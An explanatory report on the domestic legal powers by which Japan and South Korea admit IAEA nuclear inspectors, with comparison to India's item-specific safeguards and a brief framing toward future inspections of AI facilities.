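# How Japan, South Korea and India Legally Admit International Inspectors, and What This Means for AI Facilities

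## What does a foreign inspector need before entering a site?

In an international inspection, officials of an international organisation visit sites inside a country to check that its government is keeping a treaty promise. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material in power stations, fuel plants and laboratories has not gone into weapons. The IAEA calls this accounting, monitoring and inspection "safeguards". Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons do comparable work under the Chemical Weapons Convention at chemical plants, many of them privately owned.

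Japan, South Korea and India all admit IAEA inspectors. Japan and South Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons, and they accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. India has nuclear weapons, has never joined the NPT and accepts safeguards only on particular items. The three countries' laws also bear on whether international inspectors could enter the data centres and laboratories where companies train and run large AI models.

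### Consent and the power of entry

A foreign inspector needs two permissions to enter a site in Japan, South Korea or India. The first is the consent of the state. Under international law, each government decides which foreign officials may do official work on its territory, and it consents to inspection by concluding a treaty or by making an agreement with the inspecting organisation. That consent puts a duty on the government, but in most legal systems the site's owner, who is not a party to the agreement, has no duty to the inspectors until domestic law creates one. The second permission is a power of entry, which is authority under the country's own law for a named person to enter premises whether or not the occupier agrees.

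Suppose a fictional country, Norland, has promised the IAEA access to any workshop that makes parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA asks to see a privately owned machine shop, and its inspectors arrive the next day with a foreign ministry official. The owner refuses to let them in. Norland's nuclear statute allows officials to enter the premises of licence-holders, but the shop has no nuclear material and therefore no licence. The police could enter with a warrant, but a judge will issue one only on suspicion of a crime, and making the parts is legal. Norland is now in breach of its agreement, although the owner has broken no law. Under the general law of treaties, Norland cannot use the gap in its statute as an excuse, but that rule does not get the inspectors into the shop when they need to see it.

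In some countries a ratified treaty becomes part of domestic law without a further statute. Even there, the wording of the IAEA's agreements is a problem because it places the duties on governments. The access article in the IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Government of Japan* begins "The Government of Japan shall provide the Agency with access". It puts no duty on factory owners and sets no penalty for refusing.

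The IAEA's model for agreements with NPT members leaves each state to work out how its own law will let inspectors in. Paragraph 9 of the model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), requires the state to take "the necessary steps" so that inspectors can do their work, but does not list those steps. Under paragraph 25, the agreement takes effect when the IAEA receives written notice that the state has met its own "statutory and constitutional requirements". The IAEA does not review whether the state's laws would let inspectors enter private premises. Some governments prepare their laws beforehand. Japan amended its reactor regulation law for the Additional Protocol, according to Ogawa's *Implementation of the Additional Protocol in Japan*, a paper from the Japanese Safeguards Office.

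### Three kinds of IAEA agreement

How much a state has consented to depends on its kind of safeguards agreement. India has an item-specific agreement, the oldest kind still in use, which follows a model called INFCIRC/66. A state with such an agreement, in the IAEA's description, accepts safeguards on "specified facilities or materials". The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) covers the facilities that India lists in an annex, nuclear material and equipment from foreign suppliers whose terms require safeguards, the nuclear material that comes out of either, and any other place in India while it holds such material. India adds a facility to the annex "on the basis of its sole determination". Foreign suppliers can influence what is covered by making safeguards a condition of sale, but the IAEA cannot add anything. Inspectors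 may visit any covered item (paragraph 55). The agreement gives them no right of access to an unlisted plant that holds no safeguarded material.

Japan and South Korea have comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, on its territory or under its control anywhere. Japan negotiated its agreement on the INFCIRC/153 model, according to Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC). A state cannot take a plant out of scope by leaving it off a list, and material it fails to report is still subject to safeguards. But safeguards do not apply to material in mining or ore processing (paragraph 33), and a state may take material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine propulsion, after making an arrangement with the IAEA (paragraph 14).

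A comprehensive agreement lets inspectors enter far fewer places than its scope suggests. At first, they may carry out ad hoc inspections wherever the state's initial report indicates that nuclear material is present. Once the IAEA and the state have settled the details for each facility, routine inspections cover only the agreed "strategic points" and the accounting records (paragraph 76). For wider access, the IAEA must request a special inspection on the ground that the information the state has provided is inadequate, and paragraph 77 allows the additional access only "in agreement with the State". Disputes go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, or to arbitration. If the Board finds the matter essential and urgent, it can call on the state to act without delay, even during the dispute (paragraph 18). The call goes to the government, which then needs the means to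 secure entry to the site.

Both kinds of agreement also cap routine inspections, based on how much nuclear material a facility handles, measured in effective kilograms. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 1% or more counts at its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment, so 625 kg of uranium at 4% equals one kilogram of plutonium. Under the comprehensive model, a facility with no more than five effective kilograms receives at most one routine inspection a year. For larger plants, other than reactors, that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the cap is 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. This cap is never lower than one and a half inspector-years. A plant with 400 effective kilograms could receive 600 inspector-days a year. India's agreement limits the number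 of visits instead. A reactor with up to one effective kilogram receives no routine inspections, and the limit rises in steps to twelve a year for larger amounts. Above sixty effective kilograms, inspectors have access at all times.

The Additional Protocol supplements a state's existing safeguards agreement. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the material it declared, despite having a comprehensive agreement in force. According to an IAEA booklet on the reforms that followed, some of the new measures required additional legal authority, which the Board provided by approving a model protocol, INFCIRC/540, in May 1997. The foreword to the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* states that protocols with comprehensive-agreement states "shall contain all of the measures" in the model, so Japan's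 protocol is a fair guide to what any such state accepts when it concludes one.

Much of what the protocol covers involves no nuclear material. A state must describe every building on each nuclear site, its uranium mines, its manufacture of certain equipment, and fuel-cycle research that the government funds, authorises or controls. For private enrichment or reprocessing research without government involvement, the state only has to make "every reasonable effort" to inform the IAEA (Article 2.b). This duty is weaker, it seems, because governments have less control over private laboratories than over their own.

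The protocol fixes the categories and the state fills them in, but the IAEA can also name places itself. Article 5 sorts the places into tiers:

- Any place on a nuclear site, declared mines and stocks of source material, and decommissioned facilities: the state must provide access.
- Declared research and manufacturing locations elsewhere: the state must provide access, but if it is "unable" to, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means.
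- Any other location that the IAEA specifies: the same qualified duty, and at first only for environmental sampling, which means wiping surfaces or collecting soil and testing for traces of nuclear material.

Because Article 5 does not define "unable", Norland could argue that the word covers its lack of legal power to enter the machine shop, and offer records or samples from the street outside instead. The IAEA could answer that a government that never asked its parliament for the power is unwilling, and that the clause was meant for other situations.

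The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports the IAEA's position that it can credibly assure others that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities only if the state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. South Korea's record shows what the protocol adds. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the Agency asked in December 2002 and April 2003 to visit a laser research centre at the state's atomic energy institute. It could request the visits only as a voluntary "transparency measure", and South Korea refused both times. The protocol came into force in February 2004 and inspectors visited the centre the next month, although the government did not let them take environmental samples until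 it had submitted its first declaration.

### Names, visas and notice

Even with an agreement in force, a state can reject individual inspectors. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's Director General sends the government the name, nationality, qualifications and grade of each official he proposes, and the government has 30 days to say whether it accepts (paragraph 85). It may also object to an inspector already at work, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board. Under the protocol, by contrast, a government that doesn't reply within three months of the IAEA's notice is treated as accepting the inspector (Article 11).

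A right to visit on 24 hours' notice is of little use if the inspector needs three weeks to get a visa. INFCIRC/153 requires only that the state issue visas "as quickly as possible". The Additional Protocol sets a limit of one month and requires multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so that a designated inspector can already have one when a question comes up.

Inspectors also need immunity from legal action in local courts over their official work. States that have joined the Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the IAEA apply its terms. Japan accepted the agreement in 1963, according to the IAEA's treaty record, and India's safeguards agreement incorporates the relevant provisions. Entering a site without the owner's consent still requires a power of entry, which immunity does not provide.

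The notice that the IAEA must give depends on the kind of visit.

| Visit | Minimum notice to the state | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc inspection to check the state's initial report | One week | INFCIRC/153, para. 83 |
| Ad hoc inspection of material entering or leaving the country | 24 hours | INFCIRC/153, para. 83 |
| Routine inspection of a plant (other than a reactor) or sealed store with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 24 hours | INFCIRC/153, para. 83 |
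| Any other routine inspection | One week | INFCIRC/153, para. 83 |
| Randomly chosen share of routine inspections | None | INFCIRC/153, para. 84 |
| Special inspection | As promptly as possible after consultation | INFCIRC/153, para. 83 |
| Complementary access | 24 hours | Additional Protocol, Art. 4 |
| Complementary access on a site where inspectors are already working | Two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances | Additional Protocol, Art. 4 |

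India's agreement takes its notice rule from paragraph 4 of the Inspectors Document, the IAEA's general rules for inspectors, and requires no notice at facilities where the IAEA has access at all times.

All of these periods apply to the IAEA's notice to the government, which then has to notify the occupier. In the United States, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, sends written notice to the owner, operator or occupant as soon as possible after receiving the IAEA's request. When the whole period is 24 hours, a government that needs a court warrant has very little time to get one.

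Once inside, inspectors may examine records, measure material and check instruments, but they may not operate the facility or direct its staff (paragraph 87). Government escorts may accompany them but must not delay them (paragraph 89).

### Complementary and managed access

Complementary access is the protocol's term for visits to places beyond those open to routine inspection. The IAEA may not use it "mechanistically or systematically" to check everything a state has declared. It may choose places to visit on a nuclear site to assure itself that nothing undeclared is there. To visit research or manufacturing locations elsewhere, it must have a question about the declaration or have found an inconsistency in it. The IAEA must request access in writing and give reasons. The state may normally explain first, unless delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, and access takes place in working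 hours unless the state agrees otherwise. Inspectors may look around, take environmental samples and use radiation detectors. At a place that only the IAEA has named, they begin with samples and may do the rest only if the samples don't resolve the question.

Article 7, on managed access, is the most important provision for an occupier with secrets. If the government requests it, the government and the IAEA arrange the visit to protect proliferation-sensitive information, safety and physical security, or commercial secrets. The arrangements must still let the IAEA do what is necessary for credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on there. A government can say in its declaration where it expects to need managed access. Only the government can make the request, so a company that wants to keep a process hidden from inspectors must persuade its own ministry to ask.

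The IAEA also has duties of confidentiality. It may pass specific information from inspections only to the Board and to staff who need it for their safeguards work, and a state can insist that inspectors study sensitive design documents on its own premises (INFCIRC/153, paragraphs 5 and 8). The protocol adds a Board-approved confidentiality regime that includes conditions of staff employment and procedures for breaches. Paragraph 17 provides for claims between the state and the IAEA for damage from inspections, but a company whose secret leaked would not be a party to the agreement or the claim.

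Inspection also depends on the state's own accounting. Paragraph 7 requires the state to run a system of accounting for and control of nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies that system's findings with independent measurements. The state has to measure what each facility receives, produces, ships and loses, take physical inventories and report the results. India's agreement contains a similar duty for the items under safeguards. In practice a government needs a law that makes operators keep these records and hand them over, and a nuclear regulator with that authority is an obvious body to give a power of entry as well. A company that handles no nuclear material may fall outside such a law.

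### The agreements in force

Japan took about a year after signing its additional protocol to bring it into force, South Korea four years and eight months, and India a little over five years, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). The IAEA's *India's Additional Protocol Enters Into Force* (2014) records that India's protocol took effect on the day its representative in Vienna delivered notice that the constitutional and statutory requirements had been met. Because India's protocol supplements an item-specific agreement, it does not have to contain every measure in the model protocol. NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, notes that India's protocol and those of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states "vary significantly". The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 4 March 1977* (1978) gives the dates of Japan's safeguards agreement.

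| | Japan | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of safeguards agreement | Comprehensive | Comprehensive | Item-specific |
| Safeguards agreement | Signed 4 March 1977; in force 2 December 1977 | In force 14 November 1975 | Signed 2 February 2009; in force 11 May 2009 |
| Additional Protocol signed | 4 December 1998 | 21 June 1999 | 15 May 2009 |
| Additional Protocol in force | 16 December 1999 | 19 February 2004 | 25 July 2014 |
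| Form of Additional Protocol | Full model (INFCIRC/540) | Full model (INFCIRC/540) | Differs significantly from the model |
| IAEA documents | INFCIRC/255 and 255/Add.1 | INFCIRC/236 and 236/Add.1 | INFCIRC/754 and 754/Add.6 |

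## How does Japanese law let IAEA inspectors in?

IAEA inspectors' power of entry in Japan comes from the Reactor Regulation Act, Act No. 166 of 1957, which also governs the licensing and safety of nuclear plants. The government publishes an English translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Regulation of Nuclear Source Material, Nuclear Fuel Material* (1957), but only the Japanese original has legal force. Chapter XII of the Act requires people who hold nuclear material, or who make certain nuclear-related goods, to identify themselves to the state. Article 68, among the miscellaneous provisions of Chapter XIII, contains most of the rights to enter their premises.

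### Who has duties under the Act

Most of the purposes in Article 1 concern safety and security, but one is to regulate "international controlled material" in order "to execute treaties or other international agreements" on nuclear energy. This treaty purpose affects the later articles because officials may use their general power of entry only as far as enforcing the Act requires.

Article 2(12) defines international controlled material as nuclear source material, nuclear fuel material, reactors and other material or equipment subject to safeguards or other controls under Japan's international agreements. These include the comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and bilateral agreements with supplier countries. The bilateral agreements cover a large share of what Japan holds. At the end of 2025, Japan had about 213 tonnes of plutonium, most of it at power reactors, according to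 *Safeguards Activities in Japan in 2025* by the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), the country's nuclear regulator. About 150 tonnes came under the agreement with the United States. The Act doesn't list the controlled items, so identifying them requires reading the agreements or the public notices that the NRA issues under Article 2(13).

The definition leaves out the Additional Protocol, for which the Act has a separate term. Under Article 2(14), "internationally-specified activities" are the activities listed in Annex I of the Protocol. Its fifteen entries include making centrifuge rotor tubes, zirconium tubes for reactors, nuclear-grade graphite and heavy water, and building hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. A company can do most of this work without keeping any nuclear material on site.

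Anyone who wants to use controlled material needs the NRA's permission (Article 61-3). The application must state the type and amount of material, why and how it will be used, where, and for how long it is expected to be used. Companies with certain other licences under the Act, such as those to run a reactor or make fuel, don't need this permission but must tell the NRA in advance what they will use. Anyone who uses controlled material without a required permission can be fined up to three million yen. Most users must also get the NRA's approval for their accounting rules before they start (Article 61-8), and all must keep records on site (Article 61-7). These duties apply even to very small holdings. Of the 2,177 places the NRA counted in 2025, 1,877 belonged to minor users outside the nuclear industry, whose licences cover at most 300 grams of natural or depleted uranium and 900 grams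 of thorium.

A company that carries on an Annex I activity without controlled material must notify the NRA within thirty days of starting, but does not need permission. The notice must state the type and scale of the activity, its location and its likely duration (Article 61-9-4). The company must also report any change within thirty days. The fine for not notifying is up to one million yen. Notification is a much lighter burden than a licence, but it gives the government the company's address and the information it needs for its declaration to the IAEA.

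Annex I covers manufacturing and construction, but the Protocol also requires Japan to declare some fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. Article 61-9-4 does not require research laboratories to notify anyone. The NRA can instead use Article 67(5) to demand a report from users of controlled material "or other persons" on matters the IAEA has raised, but only as far as Japan needs the report to answer the IAEA under the Protocol. Failing to report, or reporting falsely, also carries a fine of up to one million yen.

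### Who may enter, and what they may do

The Act contains five powers of entry that matter for safeguards.

| Provision | Who may enter | Where | Who must attend | Power to question people | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 61-8-2 | NRA staff, or inspectors from a body that the NRA designates | Premises of users of controlled material | No one | No | What the safeguards agreement requires |
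| Article 68(1) | NRA staff | Premises of nuclear operators, users of controlled material and companies with Annex I activities | No one | Yes | What enforcing the Act requires |
| Article 68(4) | NRA staff | Premises of users of controlled material "or any other places" | No one | Yes | What is necessary to give the IAEA an explanation under the Protocol, or to secure a visit under Article 68(8) |
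| Article 68(7) | A person designated by the IAEA or by a supplier government | Premises of users of controlled material | An NRA official or an inspector from the designated body | Yes | The scope of the international agreements |
| Article 68(8) | A person designated by the IAEA | Premises of users of controlled material, or any other place the IAEA designates | An NRA official and, in cases set by Cabinet Order, a Foreign Ministry official | No | The scope of the Additional Protocol |

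Under each power, visitors may examine books, documents and "any other necessary articles" and request samples, "limited to the minimum amount necessary for tests".

Article 68(7) covers inspections under the comprehensive safeguards agreement. It also gives a right of entry to inspectors from a government that supplied Japan with controlled material. The power applies only to the premises of people who use, store or dispose of controlled material.

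Article 68(8), which covers complementary access, is much wider. It applies to "any other place designated by the International Atomic Energy Agency", whether or not the occupier has a licence, holds nuclear material or has ever dealt with the regulator, so it would cover Norland's machine shop.

The treaty limits both powers. An IAEA inspector may enter under Article 68(8) only "within the scope specified by the Additional Protocol", so the Protocol's conditions on where, why and how the IAEA may inspect apply. The Act does not restate these conditions and has no rules of its own on managed access.

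IAEA inspectors may question people at a routine inspection but not during complementary access. The drafters seem to have followed Article 6 of the Protocol, whose list of methods does not include interviews. An NRA official at the visit can ask the questions instead, because Article 68(4) allows NRA staff to enter any place and question the people there to secure the IAEA's visit or give the IAEA an explanation. Anyone who refuses to answer the official or answers falsely faces the same one-million-yen fine.

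Article 68(8) also requires an NRA official to be present for the inspector to use this power. Under the safeguards agreement, Japan may send an escort but must not delay the inspectors by doing so. If no NRA official could reach a site in time, the occupier could apparently turn the IAEA away without committing an offence, and Japan could be in breach of the Protocol. The risk is greatest when inspectors already working on a nuclear site ask to see another building there, which they may do on two hours' notice. An inspector from the designated body may escort them on a routine inspection but not on this extra visit, so the NRA needs an official on site or close by.

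The English translation is unclear about who takes samples. In Japanese Law Translation's version, Article 68 allows inspectors to request "the submission of" samples, which suggests that the occupier hands them over. But other articles in the same translation refer to samples that officials "removed", and the penalty clause covers refusal of "sample collection", which suggests that officials take the samples. The second reading fits environmental sampling better, since inspectors wipe surfaces themselves.

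The IAEA may also attach seals and install monitoring devices in the presence of a Japanese official or, under the safeguards agreement, an inspector from the designated body (Article 68(12) and (13)). Removing or damaging them without good reason is an offence. These powers are important where ordinary inspections aren't possible, as at units 1 to 3 of the damaged Fukushima Daiichi power station. The authorities there rely on continuous camera and radiation monitoring, along with extra site-specific measures. They found no undeclared removal of nuclear material there in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's annual safeguards report, *我が国における令和７年（２０２５年）の保障措置活動の実施結果* (2026).

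### The penalty for refusal

A person who refuses, obstructs or evades an IAEA visit under Article 68(7) or 68(8) faces a fine of up to one million yen (less than 10,000 US dollars at recent exchange rates). If an employee refuses on the company's behalf, Article 81 makes the company liable to a fine of up to the same amount. Article 68 does not authorise inspectors to force their way in, and the general powers it gives Japanese officials are expressly not for criminal investigation.

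The Act punishes refusal of a safety inspection much more severely. A person who obstructs the NRA's regulatory inspection at a nuclear plant can go to prison for up to a year, and most kinds of corporate licensee can be fined up to one hundred million yen. A large manufacturer could easily afford a one million yen fine to keep inspectors away from a valuable process.

Companies that need the NRA's permission risk more than a fine. Under Article 61-4, a person fined for breaking the Act is barred for two years from receiving permission to use controlled material. Article 61-6 lets the NRA withdraw an existing permission on the same ground, or suspend the use of the material for up to a year. A conviction for turning away the IAEA could therefore stop a company's work with nuclear material. A company that only makes Annex I goods has no such permission to lose, so the main deterrents would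 be the fine and any damage to its reputation or its relations with the government.

Article 76 applies the Act to the state, including laboratories it runs directly, but excludes the chapter on penalties. Officials and inspectors may enter these laboratories, but no one there commits an offence under the Act by refusing them, so the government has to make its own staff comply by administrative order.

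### National and IAEA inspections side by side

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) took over Japan's safeguards system from the science ministry under the 2012 reform that followed the Fukushima accident. According to the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA, 2024), the law that created the NRA stresses that it must use its authority independently. The NRA is formally an external bureau of the Environment Ministry, but the prime minister appoints its chairman and commissioners with the consent of the Diet, Japan's parliament. According to its *Outline of Nuclear Regulation of Japan* (2015), the NRA can also issue detailed rules without a Diet vote or review by the government's legal drafting office. The Reactor Regulation Act sets who may enter and the penalty for refusal, but leaves the details of a safeguards inspection to NRA rules. A Cabinet Order sets when a Foreign Ministry official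 must attend.

The Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC) does most of the inspection work. It is a non-profit foundation set up in 1972, before Japan joined the NPT. Under Articles 61-23-2 onward, the NRA may designate such a body to carry out safeguards inspections and test samples. The body has little discretion, because the NRA issues written instructions for each inspection with the date, time, place and items to check. The inspector must show these instructions on request and contact the NRA immediately if something comes up that they don't cover. The NRA approves each inspector's appointment and can order a dismissal. The foundation's staff count as public officials under criminal law when they do this work. An operator who objects to one of their decisions can ask the NRA to review it.

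Japan and the IAEA often carry out their inspections during the same visit. State inspectors' activities "essentially mirror" those of the IAEA inspectors they accompany, according to a brochure from the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC). The Japanese team enters under Article 61-8-2 and the IAEA team under Article 68(7), and the two can reach different findings. At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan, which is designed to separate plutonium from spent fuel, the NMCC and the IAEA share an on-site laboratory, with arrangements that allow each to reach its own conclusions. The NMCC analysed 169 samples from safeguards inspections in 2025 and found no significant discrepancy with the IAEA.

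The NRA publishes the volume of work each year, partly in person-days, with one person-day being one inspector working for one day.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities and other locations with controlled material | 2,164 | 2,177 |
| Locations that received a national inspection | 124 | 127 |
| Person-days of national inspection by government inspectors | 114 | 144 |
| Person-days of national inspection by NMCC inspectors | 1,798 | 1,810 |
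| Visits to verify facility design information | 79 | 89 |
| Complementary access visits | 25 | 25 |
| NRA person-days on complementary access | 34 | 40 |

NMCC inspectors did about 93% of Japan's national inspection work in 2025, which includes time spent attending IAEA inspections. Three reprocessing facilities took up more than a third of that work, although Rokkasho is still under construction and the other reprocessing plant, at Tokai, is closing down. They take up so much inspection time because together they hold about 31 tonnes of plutonium.

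Complementary access is rare by comparison. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's figures for 2024 list 28 visits in 2023, and there were 25 in each of the next two years. These counts leave out the Foreign Ministry's activities, so the true total may be somewhat higher. The NRA doesn't report how often occupiers objected or what kinds of places the IAEA chose, so the figures don't show how companies without nuclear material respond to a visit.

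Since 2020, the NRA has also inspected small locations outside the main nuclear facilities without the IAEA, and it reports the results to the IAEA. In 2025 it spent 22 person-days inspecting 13 such locations. These inspections give the government its own information about places that IAEA inspectors seldom visit.

Japan receives more IAEA inspections than any other country, accounting for over 20% of the agency's person-days of inspection, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *保障措置実施に係る事業者連絡会* (2026), a briefing for nuclear operators. The NRA expects the work to grow as Rokkasho and a neighbouring plutonium-uranium fuel plant near completion. In July 2025 it upgraded its safeguards office to a division, and it added four inspector posts that fiscal year and three the next. It has also set up a panel to review the domestic safeguards system.

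The IAEA's most recent conclusion for Japan covers 2025 and came out in June 2026. The agency found no sign that Japan had diverted declared nuclear material and no sign of undeclared material or activities, so it concluded that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA calls this the "broader conclusion", and Japan has received it for every year from 2003 to 2025. The Nuclear Regulation Authority reports that the IAEA reached the same conclusion for 75 of the 138 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. For the other 63, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there were undeclared activities.

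### A visit to a company with no nuclear material

Suppose a fictional company, Hoshi Carbon, starts making nuclear-grade graphite at a private factory in Japan. The graphite can slow neutrons in a reactor, including one that produces plutonium, and its manufacture is on the Annex I list. Hoshi has no uranium, plutonium or thorium and needs no permission from the NRA. It files its notification under Article 61-9-4 within thirty days of starting production. The government then includes the factory and the scale of its operations in Japan's declaration to the IAEA, as Article 2 of the Protocol requires.

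Two years later, a foreign government confirms to the IAEA that a buyer in its country has imported more graphite from Hoshi than the declared scale would allow. This inconsistency is a ground for complementary access, but the IAEA first asks Japan to explain it. Under Article 67(5), the NRA orders Hoshi to report its output and sales. The NRA could also send staff to the factory under Article 68(4) to collect information for its reply.

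Hoshi answers that some of the graphite came from old stock, but it can't find the records. The IAEA decides to visit. Under Article 4 of the Protocol, it gives the Japanese government at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and the activities it plans. The NRA then tells Hoshi. Article 68 sets no minimum notice for the occupier, so Hoshi may have less than a day to prepare, depending on how fast the NRA acts.

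Hoshi's managers worry that inspectors will see the furnace settings that give their graphite its purity. They can't themselves invoke Article 7 of the Protocol, on managed access, so they ask the NRA to do it. The government arranges with the IAEA for Hoshi to cover the control screens and route the inspectors away from the furnace controls. The inspectors still see the production line, the storage area and the shipping records.

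The next morning, two IAEA inspectors arrive with an NRA official. The inspectors enter under Article 68(8), which covers Hoshi only as "any other place" that the IAEA has designated. Article 68(7) gives them no power to enter because Hoshi does not use controlled material. The NRA official enters under Article 68(4) and must show an identity card if asked (Article 68(5)). If the Cabinet Order requires a Foreign Ministry official for this visit, that official must carry a card too (Article 68(9)). The Act does not require the IAEA inspectors to carry cards, so the manager at the gate has to rely on the Japanese official to confirm who they are.

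Inside, Article 6 of the Protocol lets the inspectors examine production and shipping records relevant to safeguards, in addition to using the usual methods of complementary access. Article 68(8) of the Act gives them matching powers over documents, articles and samples. It doesn't mention the radiation detectors that the Protocol allows, but using them presumably counts as inspecting articles. The inspectors find that a batch number is missing from the shipping records. They can't compel the warehouse manager to explain it, so the NRA official asks under Article 68(4), and the manager must answer truthfully or risk a fine.

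If Hoshi had kept its gate shut, the responsible manager and the company would each have faced a fine of up to one million yen under Articles 80 and 81. Prosecuting them would not have got the inspectors inside, and Article 5 of the Protocol would still have required Japan to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means, such as obtaining the foreign customer's delivery records.

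The visit ends when the inspectors have finished the activities in their notice, and they take their samples away. Under Article 10 of the Protocol, the IAEA must tell the Japanese government within sixty days what it did at the factory, and must report any result on the graphite question to the government within thirty days of establishing it. Hoshi has no right under Article 68 to a copy of either report, so it depends on the NRA to find out whether the matter is closed.

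### What Japan changed in 1999

Japan amended its nuclear law and regulations just as its Additional Protocol took effect, according to the Nuclear Material Control Center. The parts of today's Act that refer to the Protocol indicate what the old law lacked. They include the definition of Annex I activities, the duty to notify them, the power to demand reports from "other persons", the rights of NRA officials and IAEA inspectors to enter places that hold no controlled material, and a specific offence of refusing complementary access. A power like the one in Article 68(7), which covers only users of controlled material, would not have let the IAEA into Hoshi's factory.

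In 1999 the Diet also allowed the government to delegate inspections to a designated body, the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), which began inspecting in January 2000. The NMCC attributes the delegation to a growing need for inspection expertise and for continuity among inspectors, whereas the changes on access were made to meet a treaty obligation.

### Is the Act a model for other countries?

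In *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, Japan's representative, Shimizu (2026), called the country a "model state" of safeguards implementation in June 2026. The inspection record and the run of broader conclusions support that claim about Japan's practice. They provide little evidence about the strength of its statute, because a state whose companies always cooperate could earn the same conclusions with a weak power of entry.

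The argument for using the Act as a model rests on how it is drafted. It refers to treaty texts for the definition of controlled material, the list of Annex I activities and the limits of an IAEA inspector's powers, instead of copying them out, which keeps the law consistent with the treaty. Under the Protocol, the IAEA's Board can amend Annex I on the advice of a working group of experts, and the amendment takes effect four months later. Japan's definition would then change without a new Act, and Article 74(2) allows the Cabinet to make transitional rules for the companies affected. A country that had copied the fifteen entries into its own statute would have to amend it, and its parliament might well take longer than four months.

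However, inspectors can enter Hoshi's factory because Japan chose in its own law to give the power of entry to people designated by the IAEA, extend it to "any other place" and punish refusal, not because the law refers to the treaty. If Japan had kept every reference to the Protocol but limited entry to users of controlled material, the law would have had the same gap as Norland's. Japan's choice also goes further than the Protocol strictly requires. Because Japan gave inspectors a legal power to enter places away from nuclear sites, it could hardly claim that its own law made it "unable" to provide access there.

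Referring to the treaty also makes the law harder for occupiers to follow. Suppose the IAEA designates a warehouse that Japan has never declared. The Protocol allows only environmental sampling there at first. If an inspector asks to see the shipping records on the first day and the manager refuses, the refusal doesn't appear to be an offence, because the request falls outside the scope of the Protocol. But the manager would have to know the Protocol's rules for undeclared locations to realize this on the spot. Most managers would probably ask the NRA official, who works for a government that wants the visit to go well.

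There is also a constitutional objection. When the IAEA's Board adds an activity to Annex I, Japanese companies in that business must file notifications or face a criminal fine, even though the Diet has not voted on the addition. The Diet did accept this arrangement when it passed the law, and the arrangement is easier to defend because the list is technical. The objection would be stronger if the Board could also expand the places inspectors may enter or increase the penalties, but the Act leaves those matters to Japanese law and the text of the Protocol.

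The method also depends on a detailed treaty. Article 68(8) can be short because the Protocol already specifies the grounds for a visit, the notice, the permitted methods and the protection of secrets. If Japan used the same wording to implement an agreement that promised only "appropriate access", inspectors and occupiers could not tell what the power covered, and a court might be reluctant to punish anyone for refusing.

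## How does South Korean law let IAEA inspectors in?

A single paragraph, Article 98(4) of the Nuclear Safety Act, gives IAEA inspectors the power of entry in South Korea. It covers both routine inspections and complementary access, which Japan handles in separate clauses. Refusing an inspector can lead to prison in South Korea, but only to a fine in Japan. But the South Korean clause covers fewer places than Japan's, because it applies only to people who handle controlled nuclear items or do related research.

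### The entry clause

Article 98(4) of South Korea's *Nuclear Safety Act*, as amended in December 2020, says that people designated by the IAEA or by the government of a supplier country "may enter the business place, factory, ship, research facilities, sites, etc." of anyone who "deals with internationally controlled materials or is engaged in the relevant research" (Korean Law Information Center, official English translation, 2020). They may inspect documents, facilities and other articles, question people, and take the minimum samples necessary for testing. They must act "under the supervision of public officials" from the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, the country's nuclear regulator, and "within the scope determined by international commitments".

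The translation matches the Korean text quoted in full in *원자력검사원증의 의미와 법적 근거* (Hyung Sang-cheol, 2019), a presentation on nuclear inspectors' identity cards. The Korean is clearer in that it refers to "related" research, which an annex to the Act's Enforcement Decree specifies as research related to internationally controlled materials. Such research need not use nuclear material, since the clause already covers people who handle it.

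The Cabinet approved a further amendment to the Act in May 2026. The summary in the Asia Business Daily's *"SMR Development to Accelerate"... What Is in the Amended Nuclear Safety Act?* (2026) mentions no change to Article 98. One change allows the Commission to exempt users of nuclear fuel material with outstanding safety management from that year's regular inspection, starting in January 2027. This should not affect the IAEA, whose right to enter doesn't depend on the Commission's inspection schedule.

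Article 98(7) requires anyone carrying out these inspections to show a certificate of authority. Unlike the requirement in Japan's Act, this one covers IAEA inspectors, so a manager at the gate can ask for their certificates as well as the official's.

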